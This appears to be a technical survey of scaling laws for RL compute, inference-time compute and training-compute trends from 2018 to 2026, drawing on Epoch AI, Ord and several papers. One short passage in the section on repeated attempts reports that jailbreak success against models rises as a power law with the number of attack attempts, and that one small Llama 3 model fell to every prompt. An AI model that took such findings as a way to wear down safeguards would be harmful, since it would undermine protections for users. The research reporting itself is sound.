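The performance ceiling in reinforcement learning is much less fixed than the irreducible loss in pretraining. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the last layer's outputs with more precise numbers, without changing the model or the problems. Three repeated runs of the same recipe differed by at most about 0.02, far less than this gain. Larger batches and longer answers (up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. The Scout model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of its RL compute.

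The best recipe depends on the compute budget, because some methods that lead in short runs level off sooner. The team combined its best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL. Undoing any single choice mostly slowed training and hardly changed the level at which performance plateaued.

The compute-equivalent gain is hard to apply when RL recipes level off at different performance levels. If one recipe levels off at 0.52 and another at 0.61, no amount of compute lets the first reach 0.55, so the second's gain over it at that level is infinite. Below 0.52 the gain is finite but changes with the target. This helps explain why Forethought knew of no clean formula for the gain from RL compute.

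A law of this kind also needs a training recipe that stays stable over long runs. The team's starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when the model's answers grew so long that more than 10% of them were cut off at the length limit. Poor settings can end a reinforcement learning run, whereas in pretraining they raise the loss curve.

### Predictions at twice the compute

According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), a company announcement from April of that year, the pass rate of the new model rose in a straight line with the logarithm of RL compute. A log-linear law has the form

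R = R_0 + m × log(C / C_ref)

where m is the gain for each multiplication of compute by a fixed factor and C_ref is a reference amount. Meta reported this pattern on the training problems, both for single attempts and for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and smooth improvement on problems the model had not seen. The law has no ceiling, so it must fail before the pass rate reaches 100%.

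Meta measured compute in training steps, but steps do not all use the same amount of compute. On some tests, including AIME, the model's reasoning grew longer, then became more compressed because training penalised long answers, and later grew longer again. A line that is straight when plotted against steps may therefore curve when plotted against FLOP.

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the two laws directly in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 48,000 mathematics problems and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps, continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute, and checked the forecasts on tests of mathematics, coding and planning.

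Within the first 200 steps, the S-curve and the log-linear law were often almost indistinguishable, and both explained more than 99% of the variation on average. After that, the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear law. The model trained on both kinds of problem began to level off, so the S-curve forecast its scores better and the log-linear law overestimated them by a growing margin. A good fit to early training therefore did not show which law would hold later.

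The forecasts were highly reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but much less so for coding and planning. Scores on single tests also fluctuated more than the average. Khatri and colleagues and Tan and colleagues had checked their laws mainly in an easier setting, on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. Scores on subjects outside the training data can rise or fall. Training on mathematics raised the Qwen3 model's score on a standard mathematics test from 75.5% to 87.4%, but lowered its score for following instructions from 66.2% to 59.6%. Tan and colleagues also found marginal gains in coding and science, and their larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

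Cheng and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the similar fits. They use a simplified account in which a language model first picks a strategy, such as exhaustive search or an algebraic reduction, and then carries it out. Training raises the probability p of picking a strategy that works. Under their assumptions, p changes at a rate proportional to p² × (1 − p)², so it moves nearly eight times faster at 50% than at 10% or 90%. Both laws closely approximate a short stretch of the curve, with errors that grow roughly with the square of the stretch's length. The proof covers training on a single problem, in a phase when the model no longer improves at carrying strategies out. The theory explains the shape of the curve but cannot predict the ceiling or the exponent for a real run.

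The number of attempts allowed per problem can also affect whether training appears to narrow a model's range of ideas. Meta found that pass rates for one attempt and for 16 grew in parallel, and took this as a sign that training had made the model more reliable without narrowing that range. Cheng and colleagues tried up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On the 2024 AIME problems, mathematics training raised the Qwen3 model's pass rate from 16% to 33% with one attempt and from 51% to 67% with 16, but lowered it from 90% to 83% with 1,024. The drop is weak evidence of lost ability, because it amounts to two of the 30 problems and the rate with 1,024 attempts rose from 77% to 83% on the 2025 problems. Still, the results show that 16 attempts are too few to settle the question, because the solutions at risk are those the model finds only once in hundreds of attempts.

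### Tests at ten and a hundred times the compute

Training agents to play games takes much less compute than training language models, so Zheng and colleagues could extrapolate much further. They used Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a game of exploration and combat, and trained all their agents with one standard algorithm. They first searched for the best learning rate and batch size at small budgets and fitted laws to both. Then they trained models of several sizes at each budget, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done for Chinchilla. They fitted the Elo law and the allocation rule to budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP and tested them at 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP.

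| | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Elo gain for ten times the compute | 241 | 224 |
| Elo predicted at 10^18 FLOP | 1,152 | 2,043 |
| Best Elo found at 10^18 FLOP | 1,111 | 2,088 |
| Elo predicted at 10^19 FLOP | 1,393 | 2,267 |
| Elo reached at 10^19 FLOP | 1,312 | 2,186 |

A gain of 241 points means that an agent with ten times the compute should beat the smaller one on about 80% of levels. At a hundred times the largest budget in the fit, both predictions were about 80 points too high, so the actual agents would win about 39% of matches against agents of the predicted strength, instead of half. That error is small for such a long extrapolation. The largest Craftax agents still set a record, earning 54.0% of the maximum reward, compared with 20.6% for the previous best published result. They used 135 billion frames of play, compared with 4 billion for the earlier agent.

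However, the errors may hide a bend in the curve. When Zheng and colleagues used the model size their rule recommended, Craftax agents gained only 123 Elo points between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP, compared with the 224 the law predicts. Starpilot agents gained 210 of the predicted 241. The team trained only one model size per game at 10^19 FLOP, so a poor choice of size could explain part of the shortfall. The researchers also acknowledge that Elo ranks agents against one another but does not measure what any of them can do.

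### Dividing compute between model size and experience

The same experiments showed how to divide compute between a larger model and more frames of play. Zheng and colleagues measured model size as compute per frame and found that the best size grew as total compute to the power 0.44 in Starpilot and 0.43 in Craftax. With ten times the compute, a developer following the Starpilot rule would use a model 2.8 times as large and train it on 3.6 times as many frames. These exponents are only a little below the value of about 0.5 that researchers find for dense transformers in pretraining, even though the Starpilot agents were convolutional networks and the Craftax agents contained an LSTM.

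The rule's forecasts at 10^18 FLOP were good enough for practical use. In Craftax the predicted size was within 3% of the best size. In Starpilot it was 31% too large, but this lowered performance by only 8 Elo points, because performance changes little near the best size.

At smaller budgets, Craftax did not follow the rule. A larger model beat a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10^14 and won again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues trace this to the game's rules. Beginners earn most of their reward by fighting enemies, which is easier than finding the entrance to the next level's dungeon. Agents that learn to reach the dungeon stop fighting on the first level, because the entrance there is always open. They exchange one skill for another, so they don't need a larger network, and the smaller model benefits from seeing more play for the same compute. In pretraining the text never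 changes, so a model has no such reason to give up a skill.

The researchers argue from this case that not every environment has a scaling law, because a learning curve depends on how rewards, rules and training method interact, and another game could produce such reversals at any scale. Their evidence is one reversal in one game, at small budgets, which they left out of the fits. It shows that the rule can fail along part of an otherwise smooth trend. The claim that some environments have no usable trend at all remains a conjecture.

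The allocation question is harder for language models because the compute budget covers pretraining as well as reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues held the model and its pretraining fixed within each fit, and left a law that combines pretraining compute, model size and RL data to future work. Tan and colleagues varied model size but counted only RL compute, so their finding that larger models learn more efficiently doesn't account for the compute used to pretrain them. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shen and others that relates pretraining to the return on extra RL compute.

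### How fast RL compute can grow

RL compute grew about tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3, and Khatri and colleagues describe a similar jump between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. It could grow this fast because it started low. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, and that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

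Published estimates for individual models vary widely:

| Model | RL compute | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10^23 FLOP | about 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 GPU-hours | 3.75% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 10^23 FLOP | under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 10^20 FLOP | under 0.01% |

The second row comes from Khatri and colleagues, and the others come from Epoch AI. The two DeepSeek figures are for different models and in different units, and the larger one is an estimate with many uncertainties. The two lowest shares are for models that Nvidia and Microsoft first trained on reasoning written by other models. This reduces the need for reinforcement learning, so these shares are weak evidence about frontier models.

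Epoch AI argued that growth in RL compute must eventually slow, because one stage of training cannot use more compute than the whole. In May 2025 the largest training runs used more than 10^26 FLOP, and total training compute was growing about fourfold a year. If leading RL runs used about as much compute as DeepSeek-R1's 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the gap was a factor of about 170. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year, the gap would shrink by a factor of 250 a year and close in about 11 months. After that, RL compute could grow no faster than the total.

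The slowdown would matter because pass rates rise, at best, with the logarithm of compute. If so, a thousandfold increase in compute gives five times as much improvement as a fourfold one. An annual gain that came from scaling alone would therefore fall by about 80% when RL compute reached the frontier. Epoch AI adds that progress could slow sooner if developers run out of suitable problems, or if each large run needs many expensive experiments beforehand. It could continue longer if most of the gains so far came from better data and methods instead of compute.

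On this projection, RL compute at the leading companies would have become comparable to the compute used in the largest pretraining runs in 2026. The projection rests on the growth between two OpenAI models and a guess about where they started, so it is much weaker evidence than a disclosed budget. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark shows that the company was scaling RL separately by April 2026, but RL's share of the model's compute cannot be calculated from a count of training steps.

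## Compute spent on answering, 2024 to 2026

Reinforcement learning made it worthwhile to use much more compute after training, either for longer reasoning or for repeated attempts. Both increase the number of tokens generated. At about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 70 billion parameters uses 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP to write 10,000 tokens, and ten attempts of that length use ten times as much.

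Scaling laws for training compute omit the compute used to answer because they describe a finished model by a single number. Pretraining laws predict the loss on existing text, which stays the same however long the model later reasons. Laws fitted to RL training runs predict a pass rate, but only for a fixed number of attempts and a fixed length limit. A benchmark score depends on both the model and the compute it uses to answer, so forecasting the score requires a second law.

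### Repeated attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. They ran two of Meta's Llama 3 models 10,000 times on every problem in four sets of mathematics and programming problems. They also ran a DeepSeek model 250 times on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. Coverage rose smoothly on all five sets. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

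For most models and tasks, the negative logarithm of coverage c fell as a power law in the number of attempts k:

−log c = a / k^b

When few problems remain unsolved, −log c is almost equal to the unsolved share, so the equation is the familiar power law with attempts in place of training compute. A line through the two SWE-bench Lite figures has an exponent b of about 0.21, so ten times as many attempts cut −log c by 38%.

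The fits were looser than those for training. One Llama model deviated clearly from the curve on formal proofs, and the Pythia models solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts. But within a model family, the curves of coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts had similar shapes and differed mainly in their horizontal position. On a given task, switching to a better model in the same family therefore had roughly the same effect as multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor.

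Coverage overstates what a user gets unless some procedure can identify the right answer. Unit tests do this for code and proof checkers for formal proofs, but competition mathematics problems with written answers have no such check. On MATH, a set of such problems, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When the researchers had to choose one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

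When a checker is available, many cheap attempts can solve more problems than one expensive attempt. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

### From exponentials to a power law

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that it is surprising for the failure rate to fall as a power law in the number of attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k, much faster than any power law. They found this exponential decline on each problem they examined, although the average over the same problems followed a power law.

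The average behaves differently because it mixes problems of very different difficulty. After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the problems with p far above 1/k and almost certainly failed those with p far below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. Suppose that near p = 0 the density of problems is h × p^(b−1), where h is a constant. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so the unsolved share is

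∫ h × p^(b−1) × e^(−kp) dp = h × Γ(b) / k^b

Γ is the gamma function, and Γ(b) is constant for any given b. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions an average that follows a power law implies a concentration of very hard problems with this density.

A small example with 1,023 problems in ten groups shows the effect. The first group has 512 problems, and the model has a 1 in 4 chance of solving each one per attempt. Each later group has half as many problems as the one before and a quarter of the chance of success. The last group is a single problem with a chance of about one in a million.

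| Attempts per problem | Chance that a problem with p = 1/16 remains unsolved | Expected number of unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 877 |
| 4 | 77% | 606 |
| 16 | 36% | 318 |
| 64 | 1.6% | 161 |
| 256 | under 0.00001% | 81 |

The single problem in the middle column is soon almost certain to be solved. But from 16 attempts onwards, each fourfold increase in attempts only halves the number of unsolved problems, which is a power law with b = 0.5. The law breaks down at around a million attempts, when even the hardest problem is likely to be solved.

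Schaeffer and colleagues found such a breakdown when they re-examined data on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. As attackers tried more variations of a prompt, their failure rate against most models fell as a power law. Against one small Llama 3 model, they succeeded on every prompt within the allowed number of attempts, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law because no hard cases remained.

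The exponent therefore depends on both the model and the problem set. Dropping the hardest problems steepens the curve without any change in the model, so an exponent measured on one benchmark is a poor guide to the exponent on another. Schaeffer and colleagues used the derivation to estimate the exponent from the distribution of success rates instead of from the curve itself. In tests on synthetic data, this took 100 to 10,000 times less inference compute for the same accuracy.

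### Trading pretraining for inference

A month before o1-preview, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of spending inference compute in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. A model could make independent attempts in parallel or revise its answer several times in sequence. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2, which they had trained to revise its own wrong answers, on 500 MATH problems. Revision worked best on easy problems because the first answer was usually close, while a mixture worked best on hard problems because the model also needed to try different approaches.

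Choosing the mixture by difficulty gave better results with 64 attempts than purely parallel sampling did with 256. The saving is an upper estimate because the researchers used 2,048 attempts to judge each problem's difficulty and did not count them.

They then asked when a developer should spend compute on inference instead of a larger model. Suppose that pretraining a model takes X FLOP and that answering all its users' questions takes Y. A model with M times the parameters, trained on the same data, costs M times as much for both. The smaller model can match this total if its inference grows by a factor m, where

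X + mY = M(X + Y)

With 6 FLOP per parameter per token for training and 2 for inference, this gives

m = M + 3(M − 1) / R

R is the number of tokens the model will write for users divided by the number it trained on. As R rises, the model can use less extra compute on each answer before a larger model becomes the better choice. If the larger model is 14 times the size, that limit, m, is about 258 times the original compute per answer when R is 0.16, 63 times when R is 0.79 and 16 times when R is 22.

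When R was low, the smaller model with extra inference usually beat the larger model on easy and medium problems. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped very little, and pretraining was the better use of compute. The set-up favoured inference somewhat, because the larger model had only one attempt at each problem and trained on no extra data. As with overtraining, the best division of compute depends on how much people will use the model.

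### How much reasoning models gained

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's earlier models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. The ratio was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100 across three benchmarks and several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with a central value of about 10.

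This compute-equivalent gain is much less precise than one measured on loss curves. It depends on guesses about which base model each reasoning model came from, and it varies with how long the model may think. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined.

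For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ho and Berg credited roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. The gain is a multiplier, so an even split of a tenfold gain would be a factor of about 3.2 from each. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, disputed the split in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). Even with its thinking mode off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about twice as much as its presumed base model, so some of the apparent training gain came from extra inference.

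Ord plotted the reasoning model's score against the logarithm of its output tokens and extended the line back to the base model's token count. The gap between the line and the base model's score is the gain from training alone. The rest comes from longer answers:

| Benchmark | Points from training | Points from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
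| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord's correction for token count is sound, but percentage points and compute multipliers are different units, so the two splits need not match. The figures also come from one pair of models and rely on a straight line, which cannot hold near 0% or 100%. When Ord tried S-curves on the mock AIME, longer answers still accounted for most of the gain, but without the training the model could not have made good use of answers up to 30 times as long.

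### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Unlike extra attempts, which can never reduce coverage, extra reasoning can reduce accuracy. Gema, Hägele and colleagues built tasks to show this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). One task was to say how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, with irrelevant statistics added to the question. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the distraction was computer code instead, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%, while OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, the models' accuracy stayed high at every reasoning length.

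The researchers measured length in two ways, which support different conclusions. In one set-up they asked for a larger reasoning budget, so a fall in accuracy is evidence that extra reasoning did harm. In the other they sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. Only in this second set-up did DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with five distractors fall from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. Length could be a symptom of the error here, since a model may write more once its reasoning has gone wrong.

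Much of the evidence from 2026 has the same weakness, which is that harder problems also draw longer answers. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that accuracy fell steadily with length across 960 answers that a small Nvidia model gave to AIME problems. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy on logic puzzles dropped from 83.8% on the easiest to 5.7% on the hardest, while average token use across the models rose severalfold. The study attributes the link between length and failure mainly to difficulty. Even so, the extra tokens the models used on harder puzzles did not make up for the added difficulty.

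Direct tests of the effort setting give mixed results. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found no significant change from more effort on two tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested a coding agent on five tasks and found success rates at or near 100% on four of them under almost all conditions. On one of those four, however, the agent succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort when it had only the original bug report. Clearer written instructions also raised the success rate on that task to nearly 100%, so better input could replace much of the extra reasoning.

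The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that accuracy often rises with reasoning length, peaks and then declines. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), one 2026 study attributes the peak to errors that accumulate with each step, and finds that the best length is shorter for more capable models. A law relating accuracy to reasoning length therefore needs a maximum that depends on the model and the task. Researchers have not agreed on a formula for this relationship.

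### Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference

Later in October 2025, Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that increasing RL compute improves performance far less than increasing inference compute by the same factor. His main evidence is two charts from the same OpenAI announcement, which plot o1's AIME accuracy against RL compute and against inference compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord estimates that each axis covers a factor of about 100. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with inference compute and from about 33% to 66% with RL compute.

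The RL line is about half as steep. Because the compute axis is logarithmic, the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude of RL compute, so 100 times more inference compute gives the same gain as 100², or 10,000, times more RL compute. The 10,000 is rounded. At exactly 33 points per hundredfold increase, a gain of 60 points takes about 4,300 times the compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 rises from about 26% to 88% over a factor of 10,000, which implies about 7,400 times the compute for the same 60 points.

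Ord also checked the rule on finished models. OpenAI's o3, which had about ten times o1's RL compute, matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 likewise reached o3's scores with about a third of the tokens, but this is weaker support because OpenAI has not published GPT-5's RL compute.

The economic part of the argument depends on how much compute RL uses relative to pretraining. If RL uses 1% as much, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by about 9%. If the two use equal amounts, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord judged that the leading companies were close to using equal amounts. He argued that from then on most gains would have to come from more inference, which developers pay for again with every answer.

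Ord also converted RL compute into pretraining compute, and this step is the least secure. He took 1,000 times more inference to be worth about 100 times more pretraining, which is roughly the increase between successive GPT models. By his rule, matching that increase would take a million times more RL compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a different rate, at which 10 to 100 times more training compute saves a factor of 10 in inference. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in pretraining is worth 10 to 100 times more inference and only 100 to 10,000 times more RL compute. The second rate describes savings at a fixed level of performance, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but a difference this large means the million is a guess.

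### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agrees that more inference often seems more efficient than more RL for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference, and that RL helps largely by making longer outputs productive. It disputes the 10,000-fold figure and the claim that the cost will persist.

On the first point, the objection is that Ord read slopes from a few data points on unlabelled axes, and that better training methods can change the slope. Epoch AI cites a study of RL scaling in which an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3 used. If a new recipe doubled the slope on OpenAI's chart, 100 times more RL compute would match 100 times more inference compute, and RL's disadvantage would vanish. Ord measured his rule on OpenAI's methods from 2024 and early 2025,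 so applying it to later methods assumes that they have much the same slope. The agreement between o1 and o3 supports that assumption only over a short period.

The second objection concerns price, but the price of reaching a given score has been falling. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that such costs generally fall very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. At ten times a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first performs it would cost $500 two years later.

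The falling price addresses the worry that a given capability will stay expensive, but not Ord's other claim, that each new advance at the frontier will require more inference, because a lower price next year doesn't give anyone a better model today. Epoch AI also assumes that the trend on benchmarks carries over to real work. It concedes that this may be wrong, because distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones, tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and can be brittle elsewhere.

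### Two price trends

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured both sides of this disagreement. They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest market price of those tokens between April 2024 and November 2025. They then fitted the logarithm of this cost to the score and the date, so the date term gives the yearly change in price for the same score. The main fits include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

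| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

The interval for software is wide enough to include a rise in price. In the other two rows the price clearly fell, and it fell faster for better models. It fell by a factor of 31 a year among models with the highest GPQA Diamond scores, compared with 1.7 for the weakest group. This supports Epoch AI's claim that newly reached capabilities quickly become cheaper.

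Part of the fall in price comes from cheaper chips and competition. To remove these effects, Gundlach and colleagues used only openly published models, which any company can host, and divided by the yearly improvement in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include distillation and sparse models.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites much larger falls in the price per token, of 9 to 900 times a year. Those estimates leave out the extra tokens that reasoning models write, and they include the rapid early declines of 2023.

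Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark grew by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. The estimate rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, but it agrees with Ord's view of the frontier. Combined with the first trend, it implies that a new record costs 15 to 180 times as much as it then costs to match the previous year's record.

The two trends make it unclear how much recent progress came from spending more on inference. On GPQA Diamond, adding price to the fit roughly halved the estimated yearly improvement in scores. On the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the estimate by only 15% to 20%. The GPQA Diamond result is uncertain, because adding price changed nothing when the fit included only the seven record-setting models. Price rose over time among those models, so that fit can hardly separate the effects of price and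 date.

Data from 2026 do not settle whether the cost per task is rising or falling. *The Price of Intelligence* (August 2026) adjusts the price of a completed task for model quality. Its index rose by 0.31 a year from April 2025, but the interval ran from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45. The series covers only 14 of the 87 models on its cost frontier. It also applies token counts from the summer of 2026 to earlier months, so it would miss any change over time in how many tokens a model used.

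## Trends in training compute and algorithmic efficiency, 2018 to 2026

Many forecasts of AI progress multiply the yearly growth in compute for the largest training runs by the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, or what a given amount of compute achieves. Researchers estimated both rates mostly from models that used nearly all their training compute for pretraining. Compute growth was fairly steady from about 2018 to 2024, but has since become harder to measure. Efficiency growth has no single value, because it depends on which older method researchers choose for comparison.

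### From 10 times a year to 4 or 5

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) gave an early estimate of compute growth, based on well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time. Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI's researchers counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples processed. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually a third. For AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, the two methods gave about 4.7 × 10^17 and 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP.

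Training compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play Go. It doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. Between 1959 and 2012 it had doubled about every two years.

Training compute did not keep growing tenfold a year. By these figures, AlphaGo Zero used about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP in October 2017. At ten times a year, the largest run would have reached nearly 6 × 10^25 FLOP by May 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3, the largest model at the time, used 3 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 200 times less than that. AlphaGo Zero was also an unusual end point for a trend, because most of its compute went into simulating games to generate training data.

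Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, assembled a larger sample of 123 milestone systems. They found that compute had doubled about every six months since the start of deep learning, which is fourfold a year. In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates. The results depended on which models it counted:

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
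|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Ten largest at each date | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | after 2018 | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | after 2018 | 3.3 times | 2.8 to 4.1 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times | 3.1 to 7.3 |

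Epoch AI summarised the recent growth in training compute as 4 to 5 times a year. It attributes the faster growth of language models to catching up, since they started small and reached the frontier of all AI systems around 2020. It tentatively suggests that growth slowed around 2018 for a similar reason, because early experiments were small compared with the hardware laboratories could already buy, and growth was easy until runs passed about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters.

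The estimate also roughly matches the compute of later models. Growth of four times a year from GPT-3 predicts a largest model of 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 and 4 × 10^25 in December 2023. Epoch AI estimates 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra, which were released in those months. This comparison is partly circular, because Epoch AI had fitted the rate to data that included these models. Data from before June 2020 gave growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for the ten largest. Those rates predict 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, a range that contains GPT-4 but spans a factor of almost nine.

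### The break at GPT-5

OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each new generation of GPT. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

The explanation is the shift to post-training, the training stages after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Epoch AI supposes, for example, that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in post-training. With the tenfold gain it credits to reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training would need only $20 million of pretraining, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

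OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken more experiments, high-quality training problems and time than OpenAI had while Anthropic was ahead in coding. Epoch AI reconstructed this account from outside OpenAI, and the compute figures for both models are uncertain.

GPT-5 was part of a wider change. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than 3 times GPT-4's training compute, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have led to a 56-fold increase. The largest runs kept growing, but they no longer reliably produced the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than 3 times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its rivals. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the pretraining compute GPT-5 would have needed to stay on the old trend at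 10^27 FLOP.

Epoch AI's comparison counts only the final training run. Based on press reports of OpenAI's projected spending, Epoch estimates that the company's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI expected the old trend to return, at least for a while, because once post-training made up a large part of total training compute, scaling it up further would require more compute overall. It therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

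### What outsiders can still estimate

Calculating training compute directly requires the model's size, the number of training tokens and, for RL, the number and length of the attempts. Leading developers used to publish most of this. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size and training compute, and OpenAI has not published GPT-5's RL compute.

As of July 2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3 and came out about five years later, so the record grew by a factor of roughly 4.3 a year. If no larger run appeared in the year after Grok 4, the average falls to about 3.4. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, with an interval of 4 to 6. However, the record can look flat because developers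 do not announce larger runs.

Estimates of how many chips a developer has also put an upper limit on the compute it could have used for training. OpenAI disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million chips. For Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a common Nvidia chip. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. A million of them running at a third of that speed for three months would perform 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, five times Grok 4's training compute.

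Companies divide their chips among experiments, training and customers, and rarely disclose the split. Two exceptions are the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and reported their research compute spending in the filings. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of that spending. This is evidence that a company's largest run uses far less compute than its chip stock could supply, though the ratio at these smaller companies may differ from the leaders'.

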